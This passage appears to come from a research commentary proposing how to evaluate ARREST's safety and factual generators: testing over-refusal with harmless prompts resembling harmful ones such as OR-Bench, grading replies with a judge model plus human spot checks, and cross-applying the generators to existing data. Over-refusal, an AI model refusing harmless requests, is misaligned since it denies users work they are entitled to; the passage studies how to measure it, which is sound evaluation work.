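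Testing for over-refusal requires harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in OR-Bench, and none of them should be used in training. Searching for refusal phrases would miss evasive or rambling replies, so a judge model should assess whether each reply gives the user what they asked for, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

ARREST's generators train in minutes, so almost all of the work would be generating and grading replies. Dasgupta and colleagues could start some of it with data they already have. They could run the safety generator on their four sets of factual questions and the factual generator on their harmful requests, then install both generators and repeat the tests.
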